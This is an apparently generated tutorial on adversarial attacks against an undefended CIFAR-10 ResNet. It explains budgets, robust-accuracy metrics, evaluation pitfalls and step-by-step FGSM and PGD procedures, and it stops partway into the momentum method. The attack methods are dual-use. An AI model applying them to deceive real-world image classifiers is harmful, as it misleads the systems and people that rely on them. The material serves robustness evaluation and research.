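# Adversarial examples on CIFAR-10: how the attack and the perturbation budget change a pretrained ResNet's accuracy

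## What is being measured: a classifier, an attack and a budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice and still fool networks that do well on ordinary test images. How often this works depends on how much the attacker may change the image and how hard the attacker searches for a change that works. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is a standard dataset for measuring both effects. The network attacked here is an undefended ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

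### The images and the network

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's page for the dataset, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each class has 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap. The automobile class includes SUVs, the truck class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. Random guessing would get 10% of the test images right.

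Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Software usually divides by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1. "Pixel value" below means one of these 3,072 numbers.

ResNet is short for residual network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design because, past a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse even on the images it had trained on. In a ResNet, each block of two or three layers computes a function F(x) of its input x, and a shortcut connection adds x to the result, so the layers only have to learn a correction to x. The CIFAR-10 version begins with a layer of 3-by-3 filters, followed by a stack of these blocks, over which the grid shrinks from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8. The network then averages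 over that grid and ends in a layer with ten outputs. The 56-layer version, ResNet-56, has 0.85 million weights and got 6.97% of the test images wrong.

The ten outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a picture of a cat gets a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. The probability of cat is then 0.84. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, here 0.17, and it grows as that probability falls. If a small change to the picture moved the cat logit to 3.5 and the dog logit to 4, the probability of cat would drop to 0.35, the loss would rise to 1.06, and the answer would be "dog". The logit margin is the true class's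 logit minus the largest other logit, so a negative margin means the answer is wrong. In this example, the margin would fall from 2 to −0.5.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Most of the attacks relevant here hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value. If the entry for some pixel value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

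"Pretrained" means that the weights have already been fitted to CIFAR-10, and the person running the attack downloads them and does not change them. One GitHub repository, for example, offers such weights for several architectures and lists 93.33% test accuracy for a ResNet-18. Its models take pixel values between 0 and 1 and normalise them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Limits on the attacker apply to the pixel values before normalisation.

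The best-known pretrained ResNets were trained for a different task. The standard ResNet-18 weights from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, come from training on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories such as tench and great white shark. The accompanying code resizes each picture and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. The example code on Hugging Face's *resnet 18* page picks the largest of the model's 1,000 logits, so the model needs a new final layer and more training before it can classify images into CIFAR-10's ten classes. The early layers also differ. According to MosaicML's *CIFAR ResNet* page, ImageNet ResNets start with a 7-by-7 filter that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling step that halves the grid again. These steps would shrink a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 before it reached the first block. The CIFAR versions start with a 3-by-3 filter that moves one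 pixel at a time and keeps the full grid.

### Where adversarial examples come from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces early cases to 2004, when researchers showed how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the work on deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". The researchers used an optimiser to look for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255.

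Sensitivity to noise in general does not explain these errors, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, enough to make them hard to read, and about half still got the right label. With adversarial changes that had a standard deviation of about 0.06, none did. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

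The original search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient. The paper measured the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any one input value, and most work on CIFAR-10 robustness has kept that measure.

### Measuring the size of a change

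The L-infinity norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any pixel value, ignoring its sign. If an attacker changes an image of three grey pixels from 120, 45 and 200 to 123, 43 and 208, the changes are +3, −2 and +8, so the L-infinity norm is 8, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on the 0-to-1 scale. Changes of +8, −8 and +8 would have the same L-infinity norm, but the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 8.8 in the first case and 13.9 in the second. An L2 limit therefore caps the sum of the squared changes across the whole image, while an L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by the full amount at once.

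The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest L-infinity norm the perturbation may have. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, as long as it stays within the valid range.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should withstand the smallest perturbations because an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so the classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. Larger budgets require the further assumption that a small change under the chosen measure leaves the true class as it was. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They acknowledge that this kind of limit is artificial and a poor match for real-world threats, where nobody restricts how much an attacker can change each pixel. They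 defend it because it is exact, so different groups can test the same claim, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. But passing the test is little evidence that a model can handle rotated images or stickers on road signs.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true class, x′ for the altered image and L for the loss. The attacker can pose the problem in two ways. In the first, the budget is fixed and the attacker does as much damage as possible within it:

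maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel value in [0, 1].

In the second, the error is fixed and the attacker looks for the cheapest way to cause it:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong, with every pixel value in [0, 1].

Szegedy and colleagues worked on the second form, using the L2 norm. FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) belong to the first form. PGD takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single step.

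The answer to the second problem is the image's minimum perturbation. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on an image exactly when its minimum perturbation is no larger than ε. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has a minimum perturbation of zero. If we knew this number for all 10,000 test images, we could find the model's accuracy at any budget ε by counting the images whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε.

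In practice, nobody can solve either problem exactly for a network of this size, so every attack is an approximation. The first form also differs slightly from the attacker's goal, because it maximizes the loss while the attacker wants an error. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below one in ten and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct answer. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, which is one reason the choice of loss affects how well an attack does.

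In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the first form inside the larger problem of choosing weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples generated against it throughout training. Undefended ResNets are usually compared with networks trained this way.

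### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker that readers need to interpret a robustness figure. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Getting an image of a cat misclassified as anything else is easier than getting it classified as a ship. Robust accuracy normally refers to untargeted attacks.

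A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can do neither and has to work from the model's outputs or a substitute model. Some black-box attackers see the probability of every class, while others see only the final label. NIST also recognises grey-box attackers, who fall between these two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

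White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a test against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add that a model which withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. The assumption is realistic for a public pretrained ResNet because an attacker can download the model.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) gives formulas for the two figures that papers usually report. Let C(x) be the class the model assigns to x, let A(x) be the image the attack returns at budget ε, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all N test images, and M is the number the model classifies correctly before any attack.

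Robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Attack success rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ]

The denominators differ. The ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested has a clean accuracy of 92.6%, so on the full test set N is 10,000 and M is 9,260. Imagine an attack that flips 4,630 of those 9,260 images and leaves the 740 existing errors as errors. Its success rate is 4,630/9,260, or 50%. Robust accuracy is 4,630/10,000, or 46.3%. Subtracting 46.3 from 100 would give 53.7% and credit the attack with mistakes the model was making already. As long as existing errors stay errors, the conversion is

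robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Conventions vary. Dong and colleagues divide by N for targeted attacks, and some authors count an image as an adversarial example whenever its predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong.

Unlike clean accuracy, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one.

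### Budget and effort

"Attack strength" can mean either the budget or the attack effort. Attack effort covers the number of steps, restarts from new starting points, queries to the model and the choice of loss. Dong and colleagues use the term only for iterations or queries, and plot accuracy against it separately from accuracy against budget. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists constraints such as the budget separately from computational effort. This report uses "attack strength" for both and names whichever one is changing.

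A larger budget changes the quantity being measured. Every image within 2/255 of the original is also within 4/255, so raising the budget gives the attacker more images to choose from without removing any, and true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level. More attack effort at the same budget leaves true robust accuracy unchanged, but it can find errors that the first search missed and so bring the measured accuracy down towards the true value.

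Suppose a five-step attack with a budget of 2/255 leaves a model with 20% accuracy. If fifty steps at the same budget leave 5%, the 20% was an overestimate and should be discarded. If five steps at 4/255 leave 5%, the 20% may still be right, because the 5% was measured at a larger budget.

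## Choosing the model, the test images and the range of budgets

### The checkpoint

PyTorch does not distribute ResNet weights for CIFAR-10. A user who asked for some in the forum thread *Is there pretrained CNN (e.g. ResNet) for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100?* was told they might have to train a network themselves. Several people have published their own checkpoints (files of trained weights). Dadalto's ResNet-18, on Hugging Face, was trained for 300 passes through the training images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and has a published test accuracy of 94.98%. The *pytorch cifar models* collection has smaller networks, from a ResNet-20 at 92.60% to a ResNet-56 at 94.37%.

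Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built RobustBench, a leaderboard and library of models, to compare defences under the same attacks. Nearly all the models have some defence, but one, named "Standard", had ordinary training. It is a WideResNet-28-10, a ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters per layer, and its clean accuracy is 94.78%. Its robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 0.0% at 8/255, which a newcomer can try to reproduce.

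Running the checkpoint on all 10,000 test images before any attack shows whether it reproduces the published accuracy. The weights and images are the same, so the two figures should agree to within a few images. A gap of half a percentage point is 50 images, and the likely cause is preprocessing that doesn't match the preprocessing used in training. Very small gaps can be harmless. For instance, the training run behind the 94.98% ResNet-18 peaked at that figure and ended at 94.92%.

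It helps to check what size of image the checkpoint expects. The ResNet-18 in *Model card for resnet18_cifar10* has 94.73% accuracy, but only on images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. The enlargement then has to happen inside the model, after the attacker has changed the 32-by-32 original. Attacking the enlarged image would be a different problem, because the attacker could set 196,608 values separately instead of 3,072.

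The network also has to be in evaluation mode, which in PyTorch means calling `model.eval()`. ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide the result by a standard deviation. In training mode, these two numbers come from the current batch, so an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch, and an adversarial image that works in one batch may fail in another. In evaluation mode, the layers use averages stored during training, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect an image's logits.

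*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares two well-known adversarial training set-ups, one of which made its training examples with batch normalisation in evaluation mode and the other in training mode. The set-ups also differed in weight decay and in how PGD chose its starting point. Together these differences changed robust accuracy by about 5%, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the batch normalisation mode.

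Croce and colleagues list seven attack libraries, including Foolbox, CleverHans, AdverTorch and ART. An example's settings are worth checking before copying it. The L-infinity example for MadryLab's *robustness package* has a budget of 0.05, which is 12.75/255, and runs a targeted attack. Someone who corrected the budget but left the attack targeted would overestimate robust accuracy.

### Pixel units and normalisation

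It is safest to keep every image on the 0-to-1 scale and make normalisation the first step inside the model, so that the attack works in the same units as the budget. Foolbox's example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* does this by passing the mean and standard deviation to a wrapper around the network and setting the valid range to 0 to 1. The script attacks an ImageNet model, so its constants need replacing with the ones used to train the CIFAR-10 checkpoint. Some checkpoints divide by about 0.25 and others by about 0.20.

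A common mistake is to normalise the images first and then apply the budget. Normalising divides a pixel change by its colour channel's standard deviation s, so a budget of ε on the normalised values is a budget of s × ε on the pixels. With the standard deviations in *Model card for resnet18_cifar10*, about 0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue, a nominal 8/255 becomes 1.98/255, 1.95/255 and 2.09/255, about a quarter of the stated budget.

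The unit error distorts accuracy more at some budgets than at others. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. Accuracy was 39.15% at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. At a nominal 8/255, the unit error would raise the measured accuracy from zero to about 6%, which might be mistaken for slight robustness. At a nominal 2/255, the actual budget would be about 0.5/255, and the measured accuracy would be at least 39% instead of about 6%.

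Clipping to the range 0 to 1 after normalisation causes the same problem. Valid normalised red values run from about −1.99 to 2.06, so clipping would raise every value below the mean to the mean and cap the brightest values at about 0.74 on the original scale. The network would then fail on images changed by more than the perturbation budget allows.

Comparing the finished images with the originals reveals both errors. In Croce and colleagues' demonstration of the RobustBench package, AutoAttack prints the largest perturbation, 0.03137 (8/255), and the largest and smallest pixel values, 1 and 0. The comparison has to use the original image, not the output of an earlier round. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a published attack in which each round added up to 8/255 to the previous round's result. The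 total reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty.

### How many images to attack

If n randomly chosen images give a robust accuracy of p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, that is ±3.1 points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 with 10,000. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so using all of them leaves no sampling error for the set itself, and the ±1.0 describes uncertainty about new images of the same kind.

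Demonstrations use far fewer images. The Foolbox script attacks 16, so each image changes accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. Croce and colleagues demonstrate an attack on a defended WideResNet with 50 images and measure 52% accuracy at 8/255, while the model's official figure is 59.53%. The demonstration runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, but that can't explain the lower figure, because a weaker attack would leave accuracy higher. The 95% confidence interval for 26 correct images out of 50 is about ±14 points, which covers the gap.

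The formula fails when no images survive, because it gives an interval of zero width. If a share p of all images would survive, the chance of seeing no survivors among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 1,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Zero survivors in 1,000 is therefore consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 10,000 with up to about 0.03%. This matters for an undefended ResNet because its accuracy gets very close to zero before reaching it. Redgrave and Czajka measured 0.04% at 4/255, or about four test images in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all four about two times in three.

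Using the same images at every budget is better because it measures the change in accuracy more precisely. If accuracy falls from 50% to 45% when the budget goes up, the uncertainty in the 5-point drop is about ±4.4 points with a fresh sample of 1,000 images at each budget. With the same 1,000 images, the drop consists of 50 that switched from right to wrong, and the uncertainty is about ±1.4 points. It is sensible to choose the attack's settings on 1,000 images, 100 from each class, and then run the final measurements on all 10,000. Images that the network gets wrong before the attack stay in the sample.

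### Why 8/255, and why it is too coarse here

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their networks against PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, in seven steps of size 2. They wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, but did not derive the number 8 from any measurement of that similarity. Croce and colleagues later set the budget for RobustBench's leaderboards at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They say they rely on thresholds "established in the literature", chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Some papers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use 0.031 instead, which is about 7.9/255.

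A fixed budget is useful for ranking defences, because accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranges from 0% to 73.71% across the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. It is less useful for undefended networks, which it does not tell apart. Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 and their much larger WideResNet-34 both fall to 0.00%, and testing only at 8/255 would not show how much smaller a budget would have had the same effect.

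The ResNet-18 started at 91.67% accuracy and lost 57% of that by a budget of 1/255 and 93% by 2/255. Since it classifies fewer than half the images correctly at 1/255, the median smallest perturbation that causes an error must be below one step of the 8-bit scale. A useful set of budgets therefore needs points between 0 and 1/255, and doubling the budget each time gives detail at the low end without many runs.

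| Budget (255ths) | On the 0-to-1 scale | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Must reproduce the clean accuracy |
| 0.25 | 0.00098 | Start of the fall |
| 0.5 | 0.00196 | Steep part of the curve |
| 1 | 0.00392 | Smallest change an 8-bit image can store |
| 2 | 0.00784 | Most images already misclassified |
| 4 | 0.01569 | The last few survivors |
| 8 | 0.03137 | Comparison with published results |
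| 16 | 0.06275 | Check on the attack |

The last row helps check that the attack works. An undefended ResNet should have no accuracy left at 16/255, so if some remains, the attack is probably failing. Mądry and colleagues point out that at the extreme, with a budget above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the classes apart.

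The Foolbox script for an ImageNet ResNet-18 also uses mostly small budgets. Seven of its twelve non-zero values are below 1/255, and the smallest is 0.0002, or about 0.05/255. Dong and colleagues run a binary search on the budget instead of using a fixed grid, with 20 attack iterations at each value tried in the white-box case. Eight halvings of the range from 0 to 16/255 for each image would locate its smallest successful budget to within 0.0625/255. This search takes about as much computation as the grid and gives a smooth curve, but the grid is simpler to run and easier to compare with published figures.

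### Budgets below one step of the 8-bit scale

An image file with 8 bits per value can store 120 or 121, but not 120.25. At any budget below 0.5/255, such as 0.25/255, rounding to the nearest integer therefore restores the original image exactly. Results at these budgets apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network. They are still useful because they measure how small a change can make the network misclassify an ordinary photograph.

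When the budget is a whole number of 1/255 steps, rounding never takes an image outside the limit, because the original values are integers, but it can still undo the attack. FGSM at 1/255 moves nearly every value by exactly one step, so rounding changes nothing, but PGD often ends with fractional changes such as 0.4 or 0.6 of a step, which round to 0 and 1. Rounding can shift each value by up to half a step, which is half of a 1/255 budget but only a sixteenth of an 8/255 budget.

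Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also noted that the effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. Rounding rarely affected FGSM at a budget of 0.1, but their own attack made changes small enough for it to matter, so they reported success rates only for rounded images. Rounding most affects attacks that search for the smallest possible change. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), these attacks stop just past the border between two classes, and rounding sometimes pushes the image back into the correct class.

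*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats this gap between real-valued and storable images as a problem in its own right. To reduce it, Carlini and Wagner searched nearby integer images for one that restored the attack, and *DMS* (2024) rounds each value up or down according to the gradient. A plain measurement needs only the unrounded accuracy at every budget and the rounded accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255, where the two are most likely to differ. Saved copies should be in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes pixel values again.

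### What people see at 8/255 and above

The evidence is mixed on whether perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible, as papers often call them. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for alterations, which makes detection easier than in ordinary viewing.

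Other studies found lower rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify the altered photograph in pairs of high-resolution faces. They did no better than guessing at 4/255, and were right about 61% of the time at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people flagged 27.4% of attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

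How visible a change is seems to depend on its pattern as well as its size, and an L-infinity budget does not control the pattern. In the same 2026 paper, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from two others. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, measures distortion with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Its images average 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and *RAID* declines to call any of them imperceptible.

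The budget assumes that people will still see the same object in an altered image, even if they notice the alteration. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They took the 2,629 test images that their best adversarially trained network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then classified them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

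The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% over the whole attacked test set. They tested three colleagues who already knew the dataset, and assumed without checking that people would get all 7,371 remaining images right. The colleagues also made some errors on the original images, since the network's failures included images that people found hard before the attack. Even so, all three did at least 21 points worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack clearly removed information that people were using.

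Fort reports a less formal case in which attacks within 8/255 on two images made a defended model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly chose the same labels as the model.

Both cases involve defended networks, which probably explains much of the effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily, while attacks on ordinary networks fooled them only when they had little time to look. Faint noise rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so the attacker has to make the image resemble another class. An undefended ResNet's accuracy has already fallen to 0.04% at 4/255, so doubts about whether images still show their true class at 8/255 or 16/255 hardly affect its curve.

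## Gradient attacks: one step and many steps

For a fixed network and budget, the goal of an attack is to change an image's 3,072 pixel values so that the loss increases as much as possible. Testing how each value affects the loss separately would take thousands of runs of the network per image, but backpropagation computes this for all the values in one forward pass and one backward pass. FGSM uses the resulting gradient once, while PGD takes a small step, computes the gradient again and repeats.

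### One step: FGSM

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image and δ for the change to the image. While the change is small, the loss stays close to a linear approximation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

The attacker controls only the δs, so the task is to make the sum of products as large as possible. An L-infinity budget makes this easy, because it limits each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε whatever happens to the other pixel values. The attacker can therefore maximise each product on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product is ε|gᵢ|, and no permitted change gives more. Putting these choices together gives FGSM:

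x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Clipping the result to the range 0 to 1 keeps the image valid.

If three pixel values have gradients of 0.5, −0.02 and 3, and the budget is 0.01, FGSM changes them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by 0.005 + 0.0002 + 0.03 = 0.0352. The second value changes as much as the others, although it adds almost nothing to the loss, because changing it less would not allow larger changes to the others. Under an L2 limit, a smaller change to one value does allow larger changes to the others, so the best change is proportional to the gradient and the second value would hardly move.

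*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits the sign function from its formula for FGSM. Code that follows the printed formula would move each pixel value by ε times its gradient, which for most values is far less than the budget allows.

FGSM finds the best perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, a two-class classifier that compares one weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold. The gradient has the same signs at every point, so the best direction at the original image is still best at the edge of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the best perturbation, even for a linear classifier, because a single perturbation usually can't align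 with the weights of every class.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. In their test on CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the images. Their preprocessing gave the images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with a budget on raw pixel values.

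### Why one step can overshoot

The CleverHans report describes larger values of ε as more likely to cause an error. That holds for the best possible attack, but FGSM can get worse as the budget grows. Suppose that moving every pixel value of some image by t/255 in FGSM's direction gives a logit margin of

m(t) = 1 − 3t + 1.8t²

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and the network classifies correctly. The gradient there gives a linear estimate of the margin, 1 − 3t, which predicts misclassification from about t = 0.33 onwards and a margin of −5 at t = 2. The actual margin drops below zero later, at about t = 0.46, reaches its minimum of −0.25 near t = 0.83, and is positive again from about t = 1.21.

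FGSM always takes the largest step the budget allows. With a budget of 1/255, it moves to t = 1, where the margin is −0.2, and the attack succeeds. With a budget of 2/255, it moves to t = 2, where the margin is 2.2, so the network classifies the image correctly and by a larger margin than before the attack. The misclassified image at t = 1 is still within the larger budget, so an attack that could stop earlier would have found it.

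One repair is to try FGSM at several sizes up to ε and count the image as misclassified if any of them works. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong, Fu and colleagues describe finding FGSM's smallest successful ε with a line search, which tries a series of sizes, followed by a binary search to refine the answer. The line search comes first because a binary search alone can miss a small ε that works. On the margin above, a binary search between 0 and 4/255 would start at 2/255, where the image is classified correctly, and then try only larger sizes, where the margin keeps rising. It would find no adversarial example in this direction. A line search in steps of 0.5/255 would find one on its first try, since m(0.5) = −0.05.

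Real networks show the same effect. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) tests attacks on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, at budgets from 1/255 to 40/255, using 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. The success rate of the one-step attack fell at large budgets, while attacks that moved 1/255 per step soon reached 100%. The paper attributes the fall to the linear approximation, which no longer holds so far from the original image. At 16/255, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images and a ten-step attack on all of them. For a 152-layer ResNet, the figures were 72.9% and 98.6%.

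An earlier experiment on the same architecture found a plateau instead of a fall. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A budget of 2/255 halved the network's accuracy, which then stayed at about that level up to 32/255. Beyond that, accuracy declined slowly towards zero at 128/255, but by then people could not recognise the images either. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives an error rate of 63 to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The experiments differ in which images they include, which may explain why one curve falls and the other stays flat. In both, increasing the budget over a wide range did not make FGSM more effective.

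### Many steps: PGD

A multi-step attack avoids this by moving a short way, measuring the gradient again and correcting its direction. PGD does this as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value of the original image, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by the step size α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
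4. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to exactly ε away. This is the projection.
5. Clip each pixel value to the range 0 to 1.
6. Check the network's answer. If it is wrong, save the image and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the steps run out.

Mądry and colleagues write the update in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which in practice includes clipping to valid pixel values. The attack increases the loss, and "gradient descent" refers to descent on the negative of the loss.

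Projecting a point means finding the nearest point that meets the constraints. This can be hard in general, but an L-infinity budget gives each pixel value its own range, so it is enough to move any value outside its range to the nearer end. For the same reason, steps 4 and 5 can be done in either order. The range in step 4 is always centred on the original value, not on the value after the previous step. Otherwise the total change could exceed the budget, as it did in the attack that Fort criticised.

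The table shows how PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 changes one pixel value. The original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it can range from 92 to 108. The random start adds 3.4.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 103.4 |
| 1 | + | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| 2 | + | 107.4 | 107.4 |
| 3 | + | 109.4 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |
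| 5 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | + | 110 | 108 |

In step 3 the pixel value leaves its range and the projection moves it back to 108. In step 4 its gradient changes sign. The other 3,071 values have moved too, and the best direction for this one depends on where they are. FGSM would have set the value to 108 in its single step. For a pixel value that starts at 252, the budget would allow values up to 260, but the clipping in step 5 would stop it at 255.

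Using the gradient's sign at every step also makes the step size easy to choose, because every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α. A raw gradient can be thousands of times larger for one image than for another, so a fixed multiple of it might cross the whole budget for one image and barely change the other. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) note that researchers have puzzled over why signed gradients work so much better than raw ones, and suggest that the abrupt changes of direction may help the attack leave places where the loss is high but not the highest.

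### BIM and the momentum method

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the multi-step attack in 2016 as the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM makes the same update as PGD but starts from the original image, so every run gives the same result. PGD's random start lets it search from many different points. Some papers call BIM "iterative FGSM" or "I-FGSM".

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1/255 per step. For a budget of ε/255, they ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, or 10 for a budget of 8/255. They also tried steering the network towards the class to which it assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They thought this targeting was unnecessary on CIFAR-10, which has few classes, all very distinct.

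The momentum method of Dong, Liao and colleagues keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ × gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α × sign(gₜ₊₁)

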